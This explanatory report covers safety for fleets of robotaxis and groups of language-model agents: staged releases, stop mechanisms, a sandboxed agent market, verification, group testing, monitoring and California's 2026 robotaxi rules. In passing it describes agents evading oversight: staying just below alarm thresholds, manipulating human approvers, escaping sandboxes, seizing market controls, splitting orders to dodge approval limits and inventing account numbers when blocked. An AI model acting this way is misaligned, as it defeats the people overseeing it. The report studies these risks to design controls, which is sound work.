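Operators can guard against faulty updates with a staged release, in which a few units get the update first. How many units to start with depends on how rare a flaw the operator wants to find. Suppose a new version makes each unit stop once every 100 days on average. In a fleet of 1,000, that would mean ten extra failures a day. A week-long trial with ten units provides 70 unit-days, which gives only a 50% chance of seeing even one failure. With 50 units, the chance is 97%.

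A trial can miss a flaw that affects the group. Suppose an update raises each agent's usual load on the database from 30 to 45 requests a second:

| Agents with the new version | Total requests per second |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,575 |
| 25 | 1,875 |
| 50 | 2,250 |

A release can pass at 10% and 50% of the fleet and still overload a shared database at 100%. An operator who only counts failures won't see the problem until the last stage, but one who measures the load per agent can predict it after the first.

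Staging also has a risk, because old and new versions run side by side for a while. For example, they can deadlock if they lock files in different orders. To prevent this, the operator has to update all agents that share a set of files at the same time, or keep the two versions apart until the release is complete.

### Tying the size of the fleet to the people who help it

A fleet that relies on human assistance needs a limit that prevents the queue from growing out of control. The obvious design is a fixed ratio of staff to vehicles. In the invented blackout from earlier, the ratio was 12 assistants to 800 cars, which was enough on an ordinary day. During the blackout, each moving car needed help 7.5 times an hour, so assistants who could answer 720 requests an hour could have supported only

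720/7.5 = 96 cars.

An operator who wanted to keep all 800 cars moving in a blackout would need 100 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on other days. A cheaper design ties the number of active cars to the current rate of requests for help. When the rate per car doubles, the operator halves the number of cars in service. The city then has fewer robotaxis when other transport may also have failed. The operator must also act early, because cars returning to the depot still need help at dark junctions.

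Reid and colleagues propose a similar limit for people who review the work of software agents. The organisation caps each person's reviews at the number they can do properly in a given time, with separate caps for different levels of risk. If the load exceeds the cap, the system has to slow the agents down, pause low-priority work or bring in more reviewers.

### Partial and complete stops

If an operator knows which systems are at risk, it can stop only those. For example, it can switch off every unit with a faulty software version, or close one district to its cars. This requires an up-to-date record of each unit's version and location, and the operator may still leave some at-risk systems running. Stopping every system works even when nobody yet knows the cause, but it also ends all useful work.

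A complete stop can make the whole fleet fail at once if someone orders it by mistake or an attacker gains control of the command. Frequent automatic checks also make false alarms likely. A monitor that checks a fleet every minute and raises a false alarm once in 100,000 checks will stop the fleet needlessly about five times a year. Designers therefore often use several levels of response. Reid and colleagues suggest automatic responses that begin by slowing requests and end by pausing the whole system. A sensitive alarm can then trigger the mild response, while the complete stop requires stronger evidence.

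What "stop" means also depends on the kind of agent. A software agent can usually halt between two steps, but a robotaxi's stop command has to bring the car to a stop in a safe place.

Software agents can start other agents, so if an operator ends only the parent, the agents it created may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop signal pass down to every agent in the chain, that each agent have a maximum lifespan in case the signal fails, and that the platform cap the number of agents running at once. Restarting also needs a plan. If 50 agents return with an hour of unfinished work and all send requests at full speed, they can overload the service that the stop protected.

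A delay can be enough when the problem is a feedback loop. Reid and colleagues describe shopping agents that all switch to the cheapest insurer. The insurer then raises its price, and they all switch again. A compulsory wait between each decision and the purchase would slow the cycle and give people time to react, but it would also delay every customer who had a good reason to switch.

### When no operator controls every agent

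The designs so far work only if someone can install a rule on every member. If the agents have different owners, the designer usually has to put the limit on something they all use, such as a database. The database's owner can meter requests as they arrive, without access to any agent's code.

Some ways of dividing a total are easy to exploit if owners can register more agents. Suppose 50 owners have one agent each, and a database divides its 2,000 requests a second equally among agents. If one owner registers nine more agents, each agent's share falls from 40 requests a second to about 34. That owner's ten agents now get about 339 in total. Dividing the total among owners instead prevents this, but only if the database can tell who owns each agent. Charging for each request also removes the advantage of registering more agents, though it favours owners with more money.

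Reid and colleagues point to earlier research which found that resources shared among people can last if the users have monitoring, enforceable quotas and graduated sanctions, which start small and grow with repeated offences. For agents, the sanctions could be a warning, then a lower quota, and finally exclusion.

Keeping two robots apart also becomes harder when one of them is unknown. If both robots run the same rule, each can limit itself to half of the safe closing speed. With an unknown robot, a robot has to allow for the worst case, such as the other driving straight at it at 2 metres a second. At a distance of 5 metres, the safe closing speed is 2.4 metres a second, so the robot may advance at only 0.4 instead of 1.2. At 3 metres, the safe closing speed is 1.33, so the robot must already be backing away at 0.67. If there is a wall behind it, no rule for this robot alone can guarantee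 the separation.

Owners of software agents also need to agree on what the agents' messages mean. Reid and colleagues note that a field labelled "deadline" or "authorised" can mean different things to two firms, even when both use the same form. They suggest shared definitions, having both agents restate the terms before a deal, and a cooling-off period in which people can cancel it. All of these slow down trade, but they help avoid mistaken orders, which a buyer can't reverse alone once the supplier has shipped the goods.

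In an open environment, nobody can impose a constraint on every agent. A firm can limit what its own agent can do, so that a hostile stranger gains little from deceiving it. If the agent needs broad powers, the firm can join voluntary schemes that identify other agents and record how they have behaved. But an agent may escape a bad record by returning under a new name, or build up a good one in order to cheat once when the stakes are high.

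### A governed market for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) combines many of these designs into one proposal. Tomašev and colleagues define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI system that can perform any task that people routinely perform. They argue that it could emerge from a network of agents with complementary skills, which they call a patchwork AGI. Most safety research assumes instead that AGI will arrive as a single system that its developer can test.

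Agents can together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One finds a company's filings, another extracts the figures, a third analyses them, and a coordinator writes the report. If a much larger network became able to do almost anything this way, people might not notice at first, because no developer would have set out to build it. The proposal is meant more for such future networks than for the groups of agents that existed when it appeared.

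Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade their services inside a sandbox, a controlled environment with monitored connections to the outside. Agents would reach external data only through approved interfaces, and a person would check actions with real-world effects. The sandbox would contain separate markets with barriers between them, so an agent that runs code could not directly call one that handles data. A permanent log would let investigators trace a harmful result back through the agents that contributed to it.

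Agents in the market would also pay for the harm they do to others. If an agent fills a shared database with text that repeats its contents, every other agent's searches become slower and less accurate. Tomašev and colleagues propose a fee that rises with the amount of repetition. They admit that repetition is sometimes useful, so the fee would need a good estimate of what each piece of information is worth.

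An agent's reputation would determine which work it could take on, and an agent that broke the rules would quickly lose access. For high-stakes tasks, the agent would also have to deposit money, which it would forfeit if an independent AI overseer found that it had acted maliciously or negligently. The deposit has to be large when cheating is hard to detect. If an agent can gain €1,000 by cheating and the overseer catches one cheat in five, a deposit below €5,000 leaves cheating profitable on average. Deposits of that size could keep small firms out of the market.

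Market design is one of four layers in the proposal. Another is a minimum standard for each agent, which must resist manipulation and stop when an authorised person tells it to. A third is monitoring and human oversight. Automatic circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions, and analysts would look for clusters of agents becoming unusually capable or powerful together. The last layer is outside regulation, including insurance and liability rules. Tomašev and colleagues compare a group of agents to a company, which the law can hold responsible without first identifying the employee at fault.

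No single layer is expected to be sufficient, so the proposal relies on the layers failing for different reasons. If each of four independent layers missed one attack in ten, only one attack in 10,000 would get past them all. But if one attack in 100 exploited a weakness that all four layers shared, at least one in 100 would succeed. Such a weakness is plausible because the proposal relies on AI models to judge completed work and help with oversight, and these models may make the same mistakes as the agents they check.

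Tomašev and colleagues discuss several other problems. A completely closed sandbox would have little economic value, but every connection to the outside is a possible route for escape or attack. Agents could overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve their actions. Safety checks take time and money, so careful agents may lose business to careless ones unless customers pay more for certified safety. Agents may also learn to stay just below a fixed alarm threshold, so Tomašev and colleagues want some thresholds to be secret and to change over time. This would make it harder for honest owners to predict whether their agents will trigger an alarm.

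The most serious caveat Tomašev and colleagues raise is that a powerful company or a group of agents could take control of the market's infrastructure and disable the safeguards or use them against others. This risk arises because the directory of agents, the log and the power to stop trading all require some central control. They say that those in charge must remain accountable, but they do not specify how to ensure this. They also acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

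Hyland and colleagues raise related concerns about systems of this type, although they are not responding to this proposal. Markets and reputation systems can suffer from collusion, fake identities and regulators who serve the firms they oversee. If one coordinating agent has access to everything, it recreates the single powerful system that splitting it into many agents was meant to avoid. They suggest giving coordinators narrow duties and having several independent coordinators check each other.

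Even so, Hyland and colleagues share the central hope of Tomašev and colleagues, that it is easier for people to govern visible exchanges between limited agents than the hidden workings of one very capable model. This depends on the exchanges staying readable.

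## How is a group-level constraint verified?

An operator who has designed a quota or a minimum distance still needs evidence that the group will keep to it. Testing one system at a time is the easiest way to get some.

### What testing one system can show

If a robot completes *N* independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/*N* per trial with 95% confidence. Engineers call this the rule of three. A robot with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*N* chance of completing all *N* trials without a failure, and this chance drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*N*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, the limit is about one failure in 1,000 trials. A single failure during the trials would raise the limit to about 4.7/*N*.

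Strict targets need very long tests. In an earlier example, each of 100,000 units was allowed to fail only once in 100 million hours. Under the rule of three, supporting that target takes 300 million hours without a failure. One unit would need over 34,000 years to accumulate those hours, but the whole fleet can do it in 125 days.

Pooling the hours this way assumes that the failure rate stays constant. If the operator changes the software every 30 days, each version accumulates only 72 million hours, enough to support a limit of one failure in 24 million hours. The operator could argue that older hours should still count because an update left most of the software untouched, but would need separate evidence for that.

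Pooling also assumes that units fail independently. Suppose 1,000 robots work for 100 days without any failure, and the operator installs five updates in that time. The number of independent trials depends on the type of failure:

| Cause of failure | Independent trials | Highest rate consistent with the record (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| A random fault in one robot | 100,000 robot-days | 3 in 100,000 per robot per day |
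| A shared cause that could strike on any day | 100 days | 3 in 100 per day |
| A faulty update | 5 updates | 45 in 100 per update |

The last figure uses the exact formula because 3/*N* is inaccurate for very small *N*. The record is strong evidence against random faults but weak evidence against a cause that stops every robot at once. Using 10,000 robots instead of 1,000 would improve only the first row.

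Testing agents separately gives even less evidence about failures that need several agents. Suppose an operator tests 1,000 agents one after another on a shared database, and all of them pass. Since no two agents sent requests at the same time, the operator has run no trials of the group. To support a limit of one group failure in 1,000 busy mornings, the operator would need 3,000 trials with all 50 agents under realistically busy conditions, which is 150,000 agent runs.

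### Exploring every joint state

Model checking can replace some of these trials with a proof. An engineer describes each agent as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A program then explores every joint state the group can reach. If one of these states breaks the constraint, the program reports the steps that led there. For the two agents that each lock a file the other needs, the program would find the deadlock immediately, whereas testing might miss it for months because the deadlock depends on timing.

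Group-level constraints are hard to verify because the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of agents. Two agents with 10 states each have 100 joint states, and 20 such agents have 10²⁰. Checking all of these at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years. Real tools are faster because they skip unreachable states and handle similar ones together, but each new agent can still multiply the work by ten.

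*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for language-model agents. One method that checks a single agent's plan against a logical rule handled plans of 5 to 30 actions. Only two of the studies verified multi-agent systems, and both merged the agents into one machine before checking it. The count may be slightly low, since a later check found 11 relevant records the review had missed.

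Some questions about groups are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. One is whether certain agents can force an outcome whatever the others do. Dantas and colleagues point out that this question is undecidable in general when agents remember everything they have observed but can't observe each other's internal states, which they consider the realistic situation for language-model agents.

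A language-model agent also has no short list of states, because its next step depends on thousands of words of context. Engineers can avoid this problem by checking the software around the agents. If that software forces every agent to lock files in alphabetical order, the model checker can treat each agent as free to attempt anything. A proof that the agents never deadlock over files then holds whatever the language models write, as long as every agent eventually releases its locks and none can bypass the software.

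### One proof for groups of any size

An operator who adds agents every month would like a single proof that covers every group size. According to *Safety Verification of Wait-Only Non-Blocking Broadcast Protocols* (2024), Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether it is safe at every group size, even if each agent has only finitely many states. This is roughly because *n* simple machines can act together as *n* cells of a computer's memory. Asking whether a group of some size ever reaches a bad state can then amount to asking whether an arbitrary program ever stops, which no algorithm can decide in general.

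The result doesn't rule out a proof for a particular system. Some restricted systems have a cutoff, a group size at which the answer also holds for all larger groups. One example is a token ring, in which agents arranged in a circle pass around a token that gives its holder permission to act. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes a proof by Emerson and Namjoshi that such rings have cutoffs, which depend on the property being checked. If the cutoff is two, checking a ring of two agents is enough for a ring of 2,000.

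For agents of equal priority that share resources, *Parameterized Model-Checking for Timed-Systems with Conjunctive Guards (Extended Version)* (2014) gives a cutoff equal to the number of resources plus the number of agents that the property mentions. If the agents share two files and the rule is that no two agents may write to the same file at once, an engineer would need to check only a system of four agents.

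Testing with only a few agents can be misleading if no cutoff has been proven. The shared database from earlier would pass every test with up to 20 agents but can fail with 21. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Global Synchronization and Guards* (2020) gives an example of a system whose bad state is unreachable with fewer than 16 agents. It also explains that for some classes of system, the cutoff can be too large to be practical.

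*Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives a procedure that finds a cutoff for a restricted class of multi-agent systems, when one exists. Allowing any number of agents sometimes makes verification easier than fixing the number. *Deciding the existence of cut-off in parameterized rendez-vous networks* (2020) explains that a program searching for a failure can then add as many agents as it takes to produce one, instead of being limited to a fixed number such as 12.

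These methods suit identical agents with simple, fixed rules. They could verify the locking software that a fleet of language-model agents uses, but not the agents' judgement.

### Proofs that rely on another agent's promise

Engineers can also avoid exploring all joint states by proving a property of each agent separately and then combining the proofs, a method called assume-guarantee reasoning. Each agent has a guarantee about its own behaviour and an assumption about what the others will do.

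*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives an example that can be pictured as two robots at a bridge strong enough for only one. Each robot can wait or cross, and the only unsafe combination is both crossing. If each robot may do only what is safe whatever the other does, both must wait. But if robot B commits to always waiting, robot A can cross.

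For the combined proof, the engineer first proves that the bridge is safe if A runs alongside any robot that always waits, and then proves that B always waits, whatever A does. It follows that the bridge is safe when A and B run together. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) describes this basic rule, which avoids circular reasoning because the proof about B assumes nothing about A.

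Proofs about individual agents can fail to establish a group-level property when each proof assumes the other's conclusion. Suppose agent A holds the customer list and agent B holds the price list. An engineer proves that A will eventually release its list if B does, and that B will eventually release its list if A does. Both proofs are correct, but both agents may wait forever because neither proof establishes that either agent will go first.

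A circular argument can still be sound if it proceeds step by step in time. Suppose two agents start within their quotas, and the engineer proves that each will stay within its quota at the next step if both have done so up to now. Then neither agent can be the first to exceed its quota, so neither ever does. The argument in the file example fails because, if each agent releases its list one step after the other does, there is no first release to start from.

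*Modular Control Plane Verification via Temporal Invariants* (Alberdingk Thijm, Beckett and colleagues, 2022) identifies this problem in computer networks, where routers choose routes based on what their neighbours announce. A natural way to verify a network is to describe which routes each router may end up with, then check that every router meets its description if its neighbours meet theirs. False descriptions can pass this check if they support each other. The paper fixes this by making the descriptions state what each router may announce at each moment.

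The repaired method verified a network of 2,000 routers in 2.37 minutes on a 96-core machine. Checking an entire 80-router network at once had not finished after two hours. But the repaired method requires someone to write the descriptions, which is feasible for routers because they follow explicit rules.

Adalat and colleagues handle circular promises by certifying them all together. A program computes which actions each agent may take so that every combination of permitted actions keeps all the promises. Software called a shield then blocks each agent's other actions. The agents can learn freely within these limits, and they need no central controller during operation. However, the method needs a finite model of the environment that captures everything relevant to safety.

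### Why learned agents rarely supply the promise

The shield is needed because a proof requires a promise that holds in every situation the assumption allows, and training alone doesn't produce one. A trained agent usually comes with test results instead. Suppose 3,000 clean trials show that an agent exceeds its refund limit in less than one case in 1,000. If 50 such agents each handle a case, the chance that at least one exceeds its limit could be as high as 5%. That estimate assumes the agents behave as they did in the trials, even though each now receives messages from 49 others.

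*Compositional Reasoning for Parametric Probabilistic Automata* (2025) proves several assume-guarantee rules for systems that behave randomly, including a circular one. These rules require a mathematical model of each component's possible behaviour, and nobody has such a model for a language-model agent working with free text.

Even stating the constraint precisely is difficult. Dantas and colleagues report one benchmark on which language models translated plain-English descriptions into a formal planning language with the correct meaning only 24.8% to 34.2% of the time. If a rule is mistranslated, even a perfect proof of it would give false confidence.

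Another option is to check the promise during operation. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) does this for an agent's tool calls, the requests it sends to other software. For example, a contract can assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisation data, and require the agent to issue refunds only within the authorised limit. The supervisor tracks whether the assumption or the agent's guarantee has failed. This can help identify which part of a group is at fault, but it can't prove that a breach will never happen.

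### Testing language-model agents as a group

Since proofs cover so little of what these agents do, organisations depend mainly on tests. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, set out a method for organisations that control all their agents. This Gradient Institute report preceded the 2026 report on governance tiers. It describes six ways in which such a group can fail, with invented examples:

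- Cascading reliability failures: an agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000, and other agents order materials, schedule overtime and book trucks for the larger number.
- Communication failures: an agent that manages a power grid reports a substation as "stable", meaning out of immediate danger. Another agent tells the public that power is back to normal, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout.
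- Monoculture collapse: five fraud detectors built on one model all miss the same scheme.
- Conformity bias: agents on a planning panel adopt the first confident suggestion and strengthen each other's support for it.
- Deficient theory of mind: an agent fails to consider what others know or will do. One agent orders extra stock to meet a surge in demand, while another raises prices so far that the demand disappears.
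- Mixed motives: a stock agent splits large orders into purchases of $9,999 to avoid an approval limit that a cash-flow agent has introduced.

Reid and colleagues recommend four stages of testing that gradually increase the possible harm. The first uses simplified simulations, and the second uses a realistic but isolated copy of the working environment (a sandbox). The third is a small pilot with extra human oversight, and the fourth is full deployment with monitoring. If the results of different stages contradict each other, that is a reason to investigate before moving on. A weakness of the pilot is that the extra people may solve coordination problems without anyone noticing, and those problems will reappear when they leave.

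In a simulation, testers can repeat the same scenario hundreds of times, vary the number of agents, or cut a communication channel. They can also insert a malfunctioning agent or give two agents contradictory goals. Deliberately causing trouble like this, known as red teaming, finds rare failures more efficiently than repeating ordinary runs. Testers should configure the agents exactly as they will be in use, since a small change in an instruction can alter how the whole group behaves.

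Pierucci and colleagues also propose using simulations to find causes. The researcher writes down the local rules that might produce a group failure, runs the agents under those rules, and changes one rule at a time. If herding disappears when agents can no longer see how many others liked an item, that visibility probably contributed to it. The researcher then compares the simulation with data from real deployments, because a simulated group can produce a convincing failure for reasons that don't apply in practice.

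To allow for differences between simulation and reality, Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying the failure rate in simulation by a safety factor. If two of 1,000 runs fail and the factor is five, the estimate for real use is 1%. If no runs fail, the estimate would be zero whatever the factor, so the rule of three is a better starting point. It gives an upper limit of 3/1,000, which becomes 1.5% when multiplied by five. In both cases the factor is a judgement, and no factor can correct for a failure that the simulation omits.

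The method also requires the organisation to run all the agents together, but a firm that deals with other firms' agents usually can't do this. In the 2026 report, Reid and colleagues list multi-agent evaluation among the gaps that researchers and standards bodies still need to close.

### A test with 168,480 agents

Some published evaluations are now very large. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) used 168,480 agents, running 13 models through 17 separate "worlds" each. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which songs to recommend.

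In one world per model, 1,440 agents judged the songs without knowing each other's choices. In the 16 others, 720 agents took turns and saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. Eight of these worlds listed the titles in random order, and eight put the most recommended songs first.

When the researchers randomly split the agents that judged alone into two halves, both halves favoured almost the same songs. But when agents saw the counts, different songs became popular in different worlds, even though the model and the songs were the same. In all 13 models, when popular songs came first, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted later popularity better than the songs' appeal to agents that judged alone.

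The researchers compared the models with people in an earlier experiment on music downloads. Models that don't reason step by step were on average more than twice as unpredictable as the human groups. The gap was much smaller for reasoning models, and three were slightly more predictable than people when popular songs came first. More capable models were generally less prone to herding, so the averages may overstate the problem for newer systems. The comparison is approximate because people listened to different songs and downloaded them, while the models recommended lyrics.

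The experiment also shows how easily a tester can overcount independent trials. Eight worlds with 720 agents each contain 5,760 agents, but only eight trials of how a group develops. Even if none of the eight worlds had failed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate per world would be 31%.

### Do results from small groups carry over to large ones?

Studies that compare only small groups often find modest differences. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) had groups of three and five agents discuss a logic puzzle. The final scores were nearly the same, 0.789 and 0.798, although agents that started with a wrong answer corrected themselves slightly more often in the groups of five. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) studied how social norms develop in communities of 12 and 16 agents. The main effects it found on behaviour largely held in groups of three to eight, though one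 seemed to weaken in the largest groups.

A small effect per agent can add up. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) ran 7,150 experiments with groups of 3 to 15 copies of GPT-4.1. Each additional member reduced the odds of solving the task by about 8%. At that rate, if a group of three succeeded 80% of the time, a group of 15 would succeed about 60% of the time. Extending this trend to 1,000 agents would be a guess.

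*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) examined a much wider range. In its game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and earn points if they match. After many meetings, the population usually settles on a single word. Running a language model for every choice would have taken too much computation in large populations, so the researchers recorded how likely each model was to pick each word given every possible memory of recent games. They simulated the populations from these probabilities, and the results agreed closely with direct runs of the models.

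Larger groups of agents were more predictable, and above a certain size they always settled on the same word if they settled at all. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. A bias could also reverse as the group grew. A single agent running one Llama model preferred the word "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

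For very large populations, Flint and colleagues replaced the simulation with an equation. Let *xₖ* be the share of agents with memory *k*, and let *Pₖ(i, j)* be the probability that an agent with memory *i* ends up with memory *k* after meeting one with memory *j*. The share then changes at the rate

d*xₖ*/d*t* = −*xₖ* + Σᵢ Σⱼ *xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)*.

The first term counts agents that leave memory *k*, and the sum counts those that arrive. The equation predicts which word a large enough population will choose, so it serves a similar purpose to a cutoff. But it applies to identical agents with short memories and only two options, and the evidence that it is accurate for real agents is experimental.

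Group size has no uniform effect. In the word game, a large population reliably reached one result, while in the song experiment, groups of 720 identical models reached different results. The way agents interact may explain part of this difference. Every agent in the song experiment saw the same running totals, so an early accident could influence all of them. Some failures are also unlikely to appear in a small group because they are rare, such as when message boards broke the isolation of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. A small test is most informative when the tester knows why a failure would occur and can calculate how it grows with group size.

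### Monitoring the group in operation

Run-time monitoring can catch failures that tests missed, but most tools monitor one agent at a time. Dantas and colleagues found that it was the most mature way to enforce safety rules on language-model agents. One tool checks each rule within milliseconds. Another warned of a driving violation up to 15.84 seconds in advance, without false alarms. Neither tool had been evaluated with more than one agent.

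Blocking individual actions may also accomplish little. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor stopped up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked them, the agents tried other approaches, such as inventing account numbers. The study tested two models on one set of customer-service tasks, and nobody has replicated its exact figures.

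A group monitor has to measure whatever the constraint limits. For the database, that is total requests per second, and the interval between readings matters. Suppose the agents normally send 1,500 requests a second but reach 5,000 for five seconds. The average over that minute is

(5 × 5,000 + 55 × 1,500)/60 ≈ 1,792,

which is below the limit of 2,000. An operator who looks only at minute averages would miss the overload.

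A monitor can check the messages between negotiating agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) places software between the agents to test each message against fixed rules as it arrives. A rule might require an accepted price to match the last offer. The software is fast enough for live use, but it checks only the messages sent and doesn't prove that other possible conversations would follow the rules.

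Operators can also monitor whether failures are connected. In a fleet of 1,000 units with an average of one failure a day, the variance of the daily count should be about 1 if the units fail independently. A variance of 11 suggests a correlation of 0.01, by the formula given earlier, and the operator should look for a shared cause. This check works for causes that occur fairly often, but a flaw that stops the whole fleet once in 10,000 days would typically leave the daily counts looking normal for decades.

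### What would a safety case for a fleet have to show?

No single method covers every way a group can fail, so an operator has to combine several kinds of evidence. Companies in other safety-critical industries combine theirs in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) quotes a definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and researchers now want developers to write them for advanced AI.

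A fleet's safety case could reuse most of the evidence about a single vehicle, such as crash tests and braking distances. It would also need to make claims that no test of one vehicle can support:

| Claim about one robotaxi | Further claim about the fleet |
|---|---|
| It crosses a junction safely when the traffic lights are out. | All the cars in the area can do so at once with the assistants on duty. |
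| It stops safely when it can't continue. | Stopped cars leave enough road clear for ambulances and fire engines. |
| The new software has passed its tests. | The operator can detect a bad update and reverse it before most cars have it. |
| Its failure rate is below a stated limit. | Expected harm from the whole fleet, including shared causes, is below a stated limit. |

These claims need different evidence. The operator could support the first by simulating a blackout with realistic numbers of cars and assistants, and the third by rehearsing the withdrawal of an update. The fourth requires an estimate of how often shared causes occur, and a few years of operation without incident provide little support for one. An honest operator would state how uncertain the estimate is and limit the size of the fleet accordingly.

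The safety case would also have to state the fleet size and conditions it covers. Waymo's confirmation checks worked in smaller outages but contributed to the backlog in San Francisco once the fleet had grown. A safety case that was correct for the smaller fleet could have been wrong two years later without any change to the cars. The operator should therefore review the case before expanding the fleet, as well as before major software changes.

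Finally, a fleet's safety case relies on assumptions about everyone else on the road. For example, three operators might each plan to clear stranded cars with the same 20 tow trucks. Each plan could be adequate by itself, but in a citywide blackout the operators would compete for the trucks. Noticing the conflict would require access to all three safety cases, and an operator normally sees only its own.

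## How do regulators enforce rules on a whole fleet or market?

A regulator can demand every operator's safety case and can order a change that an operator would rather postpone. But many regulators designed their methods for a single driver, aircraft or bank. California's robotaxi rules, aviation law and financial regulation have each added powers over groups.

### California's rules of April 2026

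The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues the permits that companies need to run driverless cars on the state's roads. It adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. A company must test with a safety driver on board, then without one, before it applies to deploy commercially, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks.

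By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a fatal crash show only, with 95% confidence, that the system has fewer than one fatal crash per 16,700 miles. On US roads, about one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. Regulators can therefore use the mileage requirement to reject a very bad system, but not to identify a good one. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover 50,000 miles in four hours.

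The safety case has to provide most of the evidence. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the company must argue that its driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. Lawyers writing for Inside Global Tech point out that the rules don't define this phrase, so the DMV has wide discretion. The description of the safety case must cover remote assistance, including response times and the longest delay between car and assistant. It may also include the expected size of the fleet.

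Some of the resulting duties concern one car, and others concern all of a company's cars:

| Rule | What it requires or allows | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled stop | After a dangerous failure, a car can stop safely, away from traffic lanes where practicable. | Vehicle |
| Data recorder | A car keeps sensor data from at least 30 seconds before a collision. | Vehicle |
| Notice of noncompliance | Police report one car's traffic violation to the company. | Vehicle |
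| Emergency phone line | Staff answer within 30 seconds whenever a car is on a public road. | Fleet |
| Emergency geofencing | The company directs its cars to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials. | Fleet |
| Operational restriction | The DMV can limit the number of cars, or where and when they drive. | Fleet |

The phone line is a fleet duty because the waiting time depends on how many people call at once. If two employees answer calls and each call lasts five minutes, a third caller in those five minutes will probably wait longer than 30 seconds. To comply, a company must plan for an event like the December 2025 blackout, when many cars caused trouble at once.

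The California DMV's geofencing rule gives a manufacturer two minutes to "issue direction to its fleet", but that limit doesn't cover the time cars take to leave the area. A car 1 kilometre inside the area, moving at 20 kilometres an hour, needs three more minutes to get out, and much longer in a traffic jam. Officials can check the instruction from a timestamp, but they need separate evidence that the street is clear of robotaxis, as firefighters need it to be. The DMV's announcement does say that cars already inside must leave and that violations can lead to a restriction or suspension.

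The DMV can restrict a fleet by cutting its daily size in a chosen area, excluding types of road or weather, shortening operating hours, or requiring a person in each car. Its announcement also mentions speed limits. The regulation doesn't name these, but the regulation's list of restrictions is explicitly open-ended.

The DMV has less control over growth. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to get approval before it adds a new type of road, district or vehicle model, changes its hours, or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. The list doesn't include fleet size, so a company that doubles its fleet on the same streets may need no new permit review, even if its safety case was written for half as many cars.

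The reporting rules have a similar gap. Companies must report "immobilizations" every quarter, but the definition covers only a car that stops in a traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve or drive it. A hundred cars that each block a junction for ten minutes and then drive on without help would not be counted.

### Tickets without a driver

Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The notice records the car's number plate, the alleged violation, and the time and place. The company has to pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

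The section of the regulation that creates these notices sets no fine. Koopman told ABC7 News (*Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*) that a ticket of several hundred dollars means little to a big company anyway. He saw some merit in the argument that keeping score is enough to motivate a company, but thought the important thing is what happens afterwards.

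A notice can lead to an inquiry into the whole fleet, because it entitles the DMV to request information, including every other incident of the same type and the software version involved. If the fault lies in shared software, an officer's report about one car is also evidence about the thousands of others running that software.

The rules set qualifications and training standards for remote staff. A separate proposal, Senate Bill 1246, included a limit on the number of vehicles per remote operator, according to CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets under new DMV*. State senator Dave Cortese, who introduced the bill, wanted operators "at the right ratio". A fixed ratio is easy to inspect, but one that works on an ordinary day can leave far too few operators when every car needs help, as in the invented blackout.

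### From a construction zone to every freeway

Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in November 2025. In April and May 2026, its cars repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and construction zones in Arizona and California, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In one case, police chased a robotaxi with a couple inside through a construction zone. Waymo stopped freeway rides in May to work on the problem.

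In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars, all with the fifth generation of its driving system, according to *Policja spowalniała ruch. Robotaksówka Waymo próbowała ominąć radiowozy*, a report in the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita. This recall was separate from the one over flooded roads. Only a few of the cars had driven into a construction zone, but all of them needed the repair because they all had the software that allowed it.

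Waymo returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides after California DMV says the robotaxis*. On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101, near San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 during a traffic break, in which officers slow all the traffic behind them.

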